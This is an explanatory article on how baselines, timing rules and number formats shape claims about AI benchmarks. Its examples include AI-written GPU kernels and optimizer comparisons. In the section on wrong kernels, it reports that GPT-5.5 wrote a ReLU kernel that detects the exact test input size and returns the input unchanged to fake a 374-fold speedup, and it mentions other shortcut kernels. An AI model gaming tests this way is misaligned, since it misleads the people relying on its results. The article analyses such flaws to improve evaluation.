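# What to compare AI systems with: fixed benchmarks, timed tests and human baselines

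## What AI systems are compared with, and what is held equal

Researchers find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A score means very little on its own, because 80 points out of 100 could be the best result anyone has obtained or one that free software from ten years ago matches in a second. Claims that a system is "better" or "faster" are also incomplete unless they state what it is compared with and under which conditions.

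*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the criterion from the metric. The criterion is the quality that makes an output good, such as correctness or fluency, and the metric is the mathematical function that turns that quality into a number. People who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the number measures the right thing. The framework defines a baseline as a reference point or standard for comparison.

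The reference point is what an AI system is compared with, such as human experts. The baseline is the reference point's result on the same task, such as 90 points in an hour. Two teams can agree on the reference point and still reach opposite conclusions because they measured the baseline differently.

### Five reference points

Comparing a new method with other software shows whether it improves on what people already had. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) does this for program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a formal statement of what it must do. On one set of 433 problems, it compares ltlsynt, a conventional program that works by logical rules, with two language models, GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, and Qwen, a smaller model that is free to download. ltlsynt produced solutions to 396 problems (a separate checker confirmed 354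 and ran out of time on the other 42). GPT-5 solved 229 in the better of two output formats, and Qwen solved 50. GPT-5 did much better than Qwen, but an engineer who already uses ltlsynt would have little reason to switch to it.

A fixed target, such as a pass mark or a required accuracy, can be used to test whether a system is good enough for a particular purpose. Its advantage is that it doesn't change when rivals improve. But somebody has to choose the target, and that choice can determine whether the system meets it.

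Comparing an AI system with people helps in judging whether it could replace someone, but it is hard to decide which people to compare it with. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that claims of "human level" depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people.

Measuring whether a system helps people requires a different comparison, between people working with AI and the same people working without it. Carro and colleagues put such studies outside capability evaluation. In these studies, researchers treat the AI's assistance as an intervention and measure its effect, much as they would test a drug in a medical trial. A system may save experts time even if it scores below them, or slow them down even if it scores above them, because they have to check everything it produces.

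Claims about the pace of progress compare current AI systems with earlier ones. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models, dating from May 2024 to November 2026, on the same 50 questions about analog circuits. The best score rose from 28.83% to 98.33% over that period. This is very fast progress on a fixed set of questions. It is much weaker evidence that AI can replace a circuit designer, because none of the questions requires turning a specification into a circuit, simulating it and revising it, as a designer has to.

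### Three designs

Once the reference point is settled, an evaluator still has to decide what to fix and what to measure.

One design fixes the time and measures quality. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent a working but poor program and between 2 and 12 hours of wall-clock time to improve it. Wall-clock time is elapsed time, as opposed to computation used or hours of labour. The score depends on the state of the program when time runs out, so a different limit could produce a different ranking.

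The reverse design fixes the quality and measures the time. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes the goal of AlgoPerf, a benchmark for methods of training neural networks, as reaching a set accuracy in the least wall-clock time. One image-recognition network must reach an error rate of 22.569%, with a basic allowance of 49,918 seconds, a little under 14 hours. A method that never reaches the target earns no credit on that task, as *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) explains, even if it comes very close.

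Human baselines come in both designs, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, uses both. For a collection of software tasks called HCAST, the baseliners (people paid to attempt a task to provide a human baseline) had to reach a threshold score. For six research-engineering tasks called RE-Bench, they were told to score as high as they could in eight hours. METR then averaged the scores of those who had spent between seven and nine hours and used the result as the threshold for success. The length of an "eight-hour" RE-Bench task therefore comes from the experimenters' limit, while the length of an HCAST task can come from how long people took to complete it. The difference matters because METR uses task lengths as the unit for its time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that an AI system solves with a stated probability.

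A buyer may care more about the third design, which compares the cost of a fixed result. On the circuit questions, the cheapest model to reach 90% in June 2026 cost $79.33 to run through the whole test. By November, another model reached 90% for $4.77. Zhang and colleagues priced both models at the list prices of a single day in November, so the 17-fold fall comes from new models, not from price cuts on old ones. The fall was much smaller when the fixed result was one fully correct answer. On questions that both older and recent models could answer, the median cost of a correct answer fell from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents.

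Cost comparisons should also include failed attempts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of AI agents on a benchmark for general assistants, divides the money spent on all attempts by the number of correct answers. Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had the lowest price per token (the unit of text that providers charge for) of any model in the study. But in one configuration its accuracy fell to 22.6%, which made it poor value for money.

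The difference between this year's best model and last year's also partly reflects higher spending. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. But the price of running the best models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because those models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, performance at constant cost improved only about half as fast as raw scores did.

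### Speedup and normalised score

Two formulas recur in all of this. The simpler one is

speedup = the reference's time ÷ the system's time, for the same result.

The system is faster than its baseline if the speedup is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. Both times must be for the same result. In the synthesis experiment, ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average and GPT-5 took 107, but this 23-fold difference is not a true speedup because each average covers only the problems that program solved, and ltlsynt solved many that GPT-5 did not. Calculating a true speedup would require the times on problems that both solved.

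The other formula is

normalised score = (the system's result − the starting result) ÷ (the reference's result − the starting result).

A normalized score places the starting point at 0 and the reference at 1, so that evaluators can average over tasks with different units. In research on Atari video games, the starting point is random play and the reference is a human player. For the game Carnival, *ANO* (2026) uses 380 points for random play and 4,000 for the human, so a program with 2,190 points gets 0.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) treats 1.0 on this scale as human level and anything above it as superhuman. This interpretation applies only when the reference is a person. For a set of simulated movement tasks, *ANO* uses the same formula with another program, TD3, as the reference, so a score of 1.0 there means "as good as TD3".

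Even with the reference fixed, 1 need not be where it sits. Xu and colleagues use the formula above for tasks with a bounded measure of quality, but for tasks about running speed they use a logarithmic version:

score = ½ × log(starting time ÷ system's time) ÷ log(starting time ÷ reference's time), with limits at 0 and 1.

Suppose the starting program takes 100 seconds and the human-written reference takes 10. A system that also reaches 10 seconds scores 0.5, and it needs to reach 1 second to score 1. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, averaged 0.68 over both kinds of task. Readers can't tell from that average alone whether it beat the human-written solutions, because matching them scores 1 on some tasks and 0.5 on others.

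### An invented example

Every number in this example is made up. An AI system scores 80 points on a task in 5 minutes. Lay people, experts and an older program attempt the same task. The starting result is 50 points, which is the score for doing nothing.

| Reference point | Its score | Its time | Its time ÷ the system's time | The system's normalised score | The system is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
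| Lay people | 70 | 30 minutes | 6 | 1.5 | better and faster |
| Experts | 90 | 1 hour | 12 | 0.75 | worse but faster |
| Older program | 78 | 1 second | 1/300 | 1.07 | better but slower |

The system did the same thing in all three rows. A company could truthfully announce that it beats people while working six times as fast, and a critic could reply, also truthfully, that it takes 300 times as long as old software and scores only two points higher.

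None of the time ratios is strictly a speedup, because the scores differ. Experts needed an hour to reach 90, but they may have reached 80 after 20 minutes, which would make the speedup at that score fourfold, or after only 4 minutes, in which case the experts were faster. Only a record of their scores over time could show when they reached 80.

Using a fixed target changes the result again. If the pass mark is 75, the system and the older program both pass, the older program almost immediately. Only the experts pass if the mark is 85. The table doesn't show whether experts would do better with access to the system, because nobody in the example has used it.

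### Conditions to match

The example took for granted that everyone worked under the same conditions. In practice an evaluator can equalise, or fail to equalise, at least eight things:

- time
- tools, such as calculators, search engines or other AI systems
- information, including instructions and worked examples
- practice
- the number of attempts
- computing power
- incentives, such as pay and bonuses
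- scoring, including the form an answer must take and whether the best or the average attempt counts

It is hard to set all eight to the same value because making one equal can make another unequal. In this experiment, Egolf and colleagues gave every program 10 minutes per problem, but ltlsynt ran on an ordinary processor, Qwen on a powerful graphics chip and GPT-5 in OpenAI's data centres, so equal time meant unequal computing power. They would have preferred to equalise the product of time and hardware power, but nobody knows how to compare such different hardware, and OpenAI does not disclose what it uses. To compensate, they allowed GPT-5 only one attempt per problem, while Qwen could keep trying until the time ran out, so the number of attempts was also unequal.

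People and AI systems can get the same test questions but unequal practice and information. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a study in which people outperformed language models on grammatical agreement in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the sentences without any preparation. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

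Tools are harder to hold equal, because it is not always clear where an AI system ends and its tools begin. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. They also recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools. A system with a built-in calculator may then be compared with people who have none, which Burnell and colleagues concede is like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

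*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI builds agents for business tasks, let its human participants use Claude Opus 4.8 and compared their results with those of the same model. That is a sensible baseline for an employer deciding whether to let the model work alone, but it cannot show how the model compares with an unaided person. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill at designing experiments, gives experts and AI the same coding assistant and the same limits on time and computation, but does not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The experts also get 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field beforehand. Although only the experts get this time, it arguably makes the two sides more equal, because a language model has already been trained on much of the research literature.

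Giving one model more attempts than another can be enough to reverse their ranking. In *AutoLab*, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.50 over three runs and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36. Gemini also leads, by 0.59 to 0.53, if each model is scored on its best run. But an evaluator who compared GPT-5.4's best run with Gemini's average would rank GPT-5.4 higher, by 0.53 to 0.50.

Some conditions should not be made literally equal. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that psychologists who study reward give rodents water, children stickers and adults money, because paying them all in dollars would not equalise anything of interest. The same applies to test materials. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Image-recognition networks shown the same pieces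 declined gradually, which seemed to show a deep difference. But the experimenters had selected those pieces using human results. When other researchers selected pieces using the networks' own results, the networks showed the same sudden collapse. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, note that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, so an equally long session is harder on people.

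No study holds everything equal, so it matters which system each difference favours. ltlsynt was faster than GPT-5 despite running on far weaker hardware, and better hardware could only have widened its lead. But GPT-5 was held back by having only one attempt at each problem, and on 72 of the 433 problems it reached its text limit before producing an answer. The evidence that ltlsynt is faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it solves more problems.

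Readers can judge a comparison only if evaluators publish the conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the human test, how the developers recruited and paid them, how uncertain their scores are and how their test differed from the AI's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or is missing, and to supply another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models.

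## GPU programs written by AI: faster than which software?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once, and most large AI models run on GPUs. A GPU kernel is a low-level program for one piece of that work, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). Fast kernels save computing time and electricity, but they are hard to write. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out five years before FlashAttention, a fast kernel for its central operation.

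An AI system that wrote good kernels would therefore be valuable. To test one, you run its kernel and the existing software and compare the times. The existing software has several settings, some much faster than others, so the choice of setting can determine whether the AI's kernel is faster.

### How KernelBench scores a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 problems written in PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as one matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks. For each problem, a language model receives the PyTorch code and has to return a faster version that computes the same thing. It can replace any or all of the code with its own kernels.

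The benchmark first checks correctness by running both versions on five sets of random numbers and comparing the outputs. If they match, it runs each version 100 times, after three warm-up runs, and calculates the speedup from the mean times. The main score is

fast_p = the share of all problems on which the kernel is correct and its speedup is above p.

Suppose a model writes correct kernels for 60 of 100 problems, and 30 of those kernels are faster than PyTorch, including 10 that are more than twice as fast. Its fast_0 is 60%, its fast_1 is 30% and its fast_2 is 10%.

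The language models of early 2025 did badly. With a single attempt per problem, DeepSeek R1, one of the best, had a fast_1 of 12% on Level 1, 36% on Level 2 and 2% on Level 3. When R1 could revise its kernels over ten rounds, using error messages and timings, the scores rose to 43%, 72% and 18%. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) criticised the original experiments for drawing out only a small fraction of what the models could do, because they spent less than a dollar per problem, far less than faster kernels are worth.

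### Eager and torch.compile

PyTorch's default mode, called eager, runs each operation in a separate kernel as soon as the program reaches it. Every kernel reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back, and the next kernel has to read that result from memory. If the operations are simple, the chip spends more time moving numbers than calculating.

The other mode, torch.compile, analyses the whole chain of operations before running it. It can then merge neighbouring operations into one kernel. This merging, called fusion, keeps the intermediate results in the chip's small, fast memory. Ouyang and colleagues timed only the compiled program, excluding the time spent compiling.

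torch.compile is usually the harder opponent because AI systems also get many of their gains from fusion. For example, one version of GELU, a function that many neural networks use, takes seven separate kernels in eager mode. The language model GPT-5.5 fused them into one and ran 8.5 times as fast as eager. Much of that gain might disappear against torch.compile, which is built to do the same kind of merging automatically.

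torch.compile is sometimes easier to beat than eager. In the original experiments, R1 beat eager on 12% of the Level 1 problems but torch.compile on 38%. torch.compile adds a small delay to every run, which matters when the operation is very short. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the benchmark's makers, reports that dozens of problems on the first two levels ran in microseconds on an H100 GPU. The time needed to launch a kernel could hide the difference between a good kernel and a poor one, so the makers enlarged the problems.

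### How much of the speedup came from lower precision

Even against eager mode, some of the reported gains came from leaving a faster number format switched off in PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models that were strong in May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model made five independent attempts at every problem, without feedback, and the fastest correct kernel counted. Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5 did best, with an average speedup of 1.43. Zhang and colleagues then switched on the faster format, TF32, and tested the kernels on more kinds of input. GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. The other six models averaged between 0.47 and 0.80.

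Most of the fall comes from the number format. PyTorch normally stores a number in 32 bits: one for its sign, eight for its order of magnitude and 23 for its digits, which gives about seven decimal digits. TF32 keeps the sign and the order of magnitude but only ten of the 23 digit bits, which gives about three decimal digits.

Multiplying numbers with fewer digits takes less work. In long multiplication by hand, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, and a chip does much the same. A full-precision number has 24 significant bits (the leading 1 needs no storage), so multiplying two of them takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. A TF32 number has 11 significant bits, so multiplying two takes only 121. This needs smaller circuits, so more of them fit on a chip. The chipmaker NVIDIA groups them into units called tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of a matrix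 at a time.

The chip reads the 32-bit numbers from memory, rounds them to TF32, multiplies them in the tensor cores and adds up the products in 32-bit precision. NVIDIA says its A100 chip can do this arithmetic eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Whole programs gain less because TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions (operations that slide a small filter over the data), and because the numbers still take up 32 bits in memory, so moving them takes as long as before.

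In an example from PyTorch's *cuda.rst*, an older page of documentation, multiplying two 10,240 × 10,240 matrices took 0.11 seconds at full precision and 0.016 seconds with the less precise TF32 format. The largest error rose from about 0.004% to 0.2% of the size of a typical result.

PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplication unless the user turns it on, and KernelBench timed PyTorch with it off. A language model could turn TF32 on inside its own code and call the same NVIDIA routine that PyTorch calls. Its program would appear much faster, although any PyTorch user could get the same gain by changing one line. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) recommends turning TF32 on for networks that don't need full precision.

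On Level 2, turning on TF32 for PyTorch made PyTorch's own code about 1.9 times as fast, which cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88. The extra correctness tests then lowered the average only slightly, to 0.85. The tests had a larger effect on Level 1, where many problems involve no matrix multiplication. There they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90.

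Even with both corrections, GPT-5.5 produced a correct kernel that ran faster than PyTorch on 53% of all problems. These were mostly operations like GELU, where moving data takes most of the time. But some of its kernels gained speed by using more memory, and 28% of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch did.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the problems in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default. GPT-5.5 then averaged 0.90 on Level 1, 1.63 on Level 2 and 1.12 on Level 3, and five of the seven models beat eager on Level 2. The multiplications finish sooner in BF16, so moving data takes a larger share of the time and fusion saves more. However, GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5% of the Level 2 problems correctly in BF16, compared with 99% in the 32-bit test.

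The BF16 result suggests that the TF32 correction may go too far, because a kernel that keeps full precision is now compared with a baseline that doesn't. On one Level 2 problem, GPT-5.5's kernel had a speedup of 0.21 in the 32-bit test and 1.70 in BF16. Zhang and colleagues explain this mainly by saying that fusion had little time to save in the 32-bit test. That can't explain why the kernel took almost five times as long as the baseline, but doing the matrix multiplication without TF32 could. The average of 0.88 is a fair result against a well-configured PyTorch, but perhaps not at equal precision.

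### Wrong kernels that pass the test

The extra correctness tests addressed a different weakness, which was that a kernel could pass the original tests even if it worked only on the kind of input they used. Ouyang and colleagues had checked whether five random inputs were enough by testing 100 kernels on both five and 100 inputs. Each kernel either passed on every input or failed on every input, so the verdicts were the same. But the added inputs were of the same kind, so they couldn't show whether a kernel would fail on other kinds.

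GPT-5.5 wrote such a kernel for ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. All the test inputs lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. When the input had exactly the dimensions used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged, for a recorded 374-fold speedup. For any other dimensions it ran a proper kernel, so testing it on inputs of other sizes would not have caught the trick.

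Zhang and colleagues kept the input sizes the same and multiplied the values by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs revealed the ReLU kernel's failure and most of the others.

Some wrong kernels still got through. Two language models reviewed the code of 453 kernels that had passed every test and still beat PyTorch. They agreed on six suspects, and the researchers judged four of these to be shortcuts. One of the four, written by the model Kimi K2.6, multiplied the entries of a large table by the wrong numbers. The final output was an average over about a billion random entries, so it was almost the same as the correct one, and the kernel passed with a speedup of 8.3. This looks more like a mistake than a trick, but it affects the score in the same way. Only one reviewing model flagged another 34 kernels, mostly for how they handled unusual inputs, so the count depends on how strict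 the reviewer is.

### Results against torch.compile

Zhang and colleagues compared the kernels only with eager mode. Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *KernelOPT*, used torch.compile as their main baseline, with its most thorough tuning option on. Their system, built around Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeatedly writes, measures and revises kernels. They also timed eager mode, so results can be converted between the two baselines. On Level 1, torch.compile was 1.22 times as fast as eager mode, compared with 1.56 times on Level 2 and 1.43 times on Level 3.

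Consider a kernel that is 1.4 times as fast as eager. Dividing 1.4 by torch.compile's own speedup gives the kernel's speedup over torch.compile.

| Level | torch.compile's speedup over eager | Kernel's speedup over eager | Kernel's speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.40 | 0.98 |

A developer could truthfully advertise a 40% gain on Level 2 even though a user who already had torch.compile switched on would lose about 10% in speed by adopting the kernel. This conversion works for averages on the hardware Poddar and colleagues used, but on any single problem torch.compile may help far more or not at all. Researchers who invent methods of training neural networks can create the same false impression by comparing them with an older method whose settings they haven't tuned.

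KernelOPT beat torch.compile by an average factor of 1.40 on Level 1, 1.15 on Level 2 and 1.07 on Level 3. But using this stronger baseline didn't remove the problem of precision. The system gained more than 3% on 70 problems. In 16 of them, its solution used or allowed reduced precision, and in one more it left the precision to the default settings of Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Counting those 17 as no gain lowers the averages to 1.14, 1.07 and 1.04.

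In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model, Dr. Kernel-14B, to write kernels. They compared it with two leading models of late 2025, scoring all three against both baselines. The table gives the share of Level 2 attempts that were correct and faster than each baseline, and the share that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast.

| System | Beats eager | Beats torch.compile | Beats eager by 1.2 | Beats torch.compile by 1.2 |
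|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 20.5% | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2% | 23.5% | 25.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 28.6% | 3.6% |

Speedups of 20% or more almost disappear when the programs are compared with torch.compile instead of PyTorch's eager mode. The ranking also changes, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 beating eager mode most often of the three systems but torch.compile least often. The gaps between the systems are small, so this change in ranking is weaker evidence than the overall drop in speedups.

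Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to "lazy optimisation", in which a model replaces one trivial operation with its own kernel and leaves the rest to PyTorch. In one case, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time. Such changes can produce a tiny gain over eager mode, but they rarely beat a program that the compiler has already optimised.

The baseline made less difference on Levels 1 and 3. The share of Dr. Kernel-14B's attempts that beat the baseline fell from 20.3% to 17.8% on Level 1 and rose from 8.8% to 9.2% on Level 3.

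### Averaging the speedups

Most of the averages above are geometric means, calculated as the nth root of the product of n speedups. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is misleading for ratios. If one kernel is twice as fast as its baseline and another is half as fast, the arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which suggests a gain, while the geometric mean is 1.

A few very large speedups can pull the arithmetic mean far above the geometric mean. A table in *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists the KernelBlaster system with an arithmetic mean speedup of 10.2 on Level 2 and a geometric mean of 2.6.

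Geometric means also allow the conversion in the previous section. If both averages cover the same problems, dividing one by the other gives exactly the average speedup over the new baseline. In Poddar and colleagues' Level 2 results, KernelOPT's average speedup over eager is 1.79 and torch.compile's is 1.56. Dividing 1.79 by 1.56 gives 1.15, which matches the speedup they report for KernelOPT over torch.compile.

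The choice of which problems to include matters just as much. KernelOPT improved 23 of the 100 Level 2 problems by more than 3%, with an average speedup of 1.84 on those 23. The average of 1.15 (1.84 raised to the power 23/100) covers all 100 problems and counts each failure as a speedup of 1, assuming that a user would keep the torch.compile version. The median was 1.00, so the system gave no speedup on a typical problem.

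An average speedup that leaves out failures can rise just because the test became stricter. Zhang and colleagues allowed small numerical differences between a kernel's output and PyTorch's. When they tightened the tolerance tenfold, the share of Level 1 problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose only because the stricter test removed kernels that add up very many numbers. Those kernels pick up more rounding error and also tended to be slow.

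A few unusual problems can have a similar effect. The correct answer to three Level 2 problems is zero for every input. GPT-5.5 identified this and wrote programs that return zeros, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235. Zhang and colleagues excluded these problems. Including them would raise GPT-5.5's Level 2 average from 0.85 to about 0.98.

fast_p avoids these distortions because failures stay in the denominator and no single result counts for more than one problem. The cost is that fast_1 treats a kernel that is 1% faster the same as one that is ten times as fast.

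These averages don't measure how much time a user would save overall. If a kernel accounts for a fifth of a program's running time, making it 6.6 times as fast makes the whole program only 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 6.6) = 1.2 times as fast. *FastKernels* (2026) tested kernels inside software that serves AI models to users. Individual kernels ran up to 6.6 times as fast, but the whole system ran at most 1.25 times as fast, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes.

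### The case for eager mode

There are still good reasons to use eager mode as a baseline. Ouyang and colleagues chose it for most of their analysis because results against torch.compile varied with its configuration. Across the five configurations they tried, fast_1 on Level 2 ranged from 28% to 52% for R1 and from 8% to 37% for OpenAI's o1. A researcher could therefore pick the configuration that made a model look best.

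Zhang and colleagues add that torch.compile fails on some real programs, and that switching to it would have answered a different question from KernelBench's. They also expected torch.compile to be faster than eager on Levels 2 and 3, so eager was the easier baseline for the AI to beat. This is a strong defence of their own conclusion, because if the models' kernels are slower on average than an easy baseline, they will also be slower than a harder one. But it doesn't support a claim that AI beats existing software, because beating an easy baseline doesn't show that AI would beat a harder one.

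The variation between configurations seems to me a reason to publish several results, not to drop the compiler.

How hard eager is to beat also depends on the GPU. *KernelBenchX* (2026) ran AI-written kernels on several GPUs, and the share of correct kernels that were slower than eager ranged from 18% on one chip to 76% on another. Poddar and colleagues' search used about 1,100 GPU-hours on 250 problems, and anyone willing to use that much computing time to get faster kernels would surely try the compiler first.

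Another option is to compare kernels with the limits of the hardware. A program can't finish before the chip has done the necessary arithmetic or moved the necessary data, so

shortest possible time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes ÷ peak bytes per second).

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) uses a refined version of this limit. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a chosen software baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. The limit provides a fixed target, although simple versions of the formula can set a speed that no real program could reach.

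*KernelShift* (2026) applied the formula to kernels for ordinary Arm processors instead of GPUs. Expert-written kernels from two collections, ncnn and llama.cpp, reached only 7–8% of the theoretical maximum speed, and the leading AI agents reached two to three times that speed. Expert-written kernels from a third collection, KleidiAI, reached 43%, and no agent beat them.

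## Training methods raced to a fixed target

A better training method reaches the same result with less calculation, unlike a faster kernel, which does the same calculation in less time. The savings could be large, since pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, accounted for over 95% of DeepSeek V3's training cost, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have often claimed that a new method would halve this cost, but many of them had compared it with an old method whose settings were badly chosen.

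### What an optimizer does

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. At each training step, the network makes predictions on a batch of data, and the computer calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The computer then calculates the gradient, which shows for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The optimizer is the rule that uses the gradients to change the parameters.

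The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, is

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient.

It uses one learning rate for everything, although some parts of a language model have much larger gradients than others. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × (m ÷ (√v + ε) + weight decay × old parameter).

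Dividing by √v makes the steps more even across parameters. If one parameter's gradients are always 100 times as large as another's, its m and √v are both 100 times as large, so m/√v is the same for both. The weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Someone has to choose the hyperparameters before training starts. These include the learning rate, the weight decay, ε and the length of the two averages.

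New training methods are usually compared with AdamW because most developers of large language models already use it. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, attributes this popularity to AdamW's strong record on such models. One drawback is that its two averages take up about 8 gigabytes of memory for a model with a billion parameters. Some alternatives, such as Lion, save memory by keeping only one average. Others, such as Muon and SOAP, treat each table of parameters as a matrix and transform the whole update at once, instead of adjusting each number separately.

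### Steps, tokens and seconds

For a training speedup, the result that both optimizers must reach is a set loss. Researchers can count the training steps, tokens of text or wall-clock time that each one needs to get there. Steps and tokens give the same ratio if both methods use the same batch size, but wall-clock time may not, because a complicated update takes longer:

wall-clock speedup = step speedup ÷ (the new method's time per step ÷ AdamW's time per step).

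If AdamW needs 1.3 times as many steps but the new method takes 1.5 times as long per step, the wall-clock speedup is 0.87, so the new method is slower.

A training method can add much more to the time each step takes than to the arithmetic. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) found that SOAP added 0.3% to the arithmetic in each step of training an image network but 190% to the time. Muon added 0.6% to the arithmetic and 104% to the time, so it would have to reach the target in less than half as many steps as AdamW to save any time. Both methods do many small matrix operations, which leave most of a GPU idle. On the study's text and molecule networks, the matrix-based methods took 8% to 52% longer per step than AdamW.

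These overheads depend partly on how well the method is implemented. Wen and colleagues cite work that brought the overheads below 10%, so they mainly count tokens.

### What a tuned AdamW does to the claims

The new optimizers that Wen and colleagues list were reported to train 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW, most often twice as fast. Several of the experiments behind those figures ran AdamW with the learning rate published for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only that learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup most often reported for the new optimizers.

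Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten challengers with equal care. They started from settings close to those in each method's original paper and varied one setting at a time. They kept any change that lowered the final loss by more than 0.003 and stopped when no change did. For AdamW on their smallest model, doubling the warm-up (the opening period in which the learning rate rises) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

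They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For another six, which needed more compute, they retuned only the settings whose best value had changed with scale. For the largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings from the twelve smaller cases. A full search for AdamW at that size improved on the predicted settings by no more than 0.003.

Each speedup is the amount of data AdamW would need to match the challenger's loss, divided by the amount the challenger used. The AdamW figure is an estimate from a curve fitted to its loss at different amounts of data. If a challenger used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

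No method was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. On models of up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based optimizers averaged about 1.3 times its speed, and those that adjust each parameter separately stayed below 1.2. At 1.2 billion parameters, the three challengers that Wen and colleagues tested, including Muon and SOAP, were only about 1.1 times as fast. If each step took 10% longer, that gain would disappear. The choice of optimizer also made no visible difference to the models' abilities. Across ten tests of language and reasoning, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98%.

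The original SOAP paper reported a speedup of 1.4 times over a separately tuned AdamW, the claim closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. This suggests that weak baselines explain the claims of 2 times and above better than bad luck or small models do.

Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so giving every optimizer the same settings would have handicapped at least one of these two.

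Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that a method called MARS beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found the reverse in a similar comparison. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains most of the difference. Their batches held at least 400,000 tokens, while the most heavily tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues used batches of 20,000 or 100,000, which suit a smaller set of chips. If they are right, the better optimizer depends partly on the number of chips.

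### Why the order midway misleads

Training runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end. A high rate makes large, noisy steps that keep the loss high, and the loss drops quickly once the steps shrink. A method may look worse halfway through only because its loss has not dropped yet. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times as the learning rate fell.

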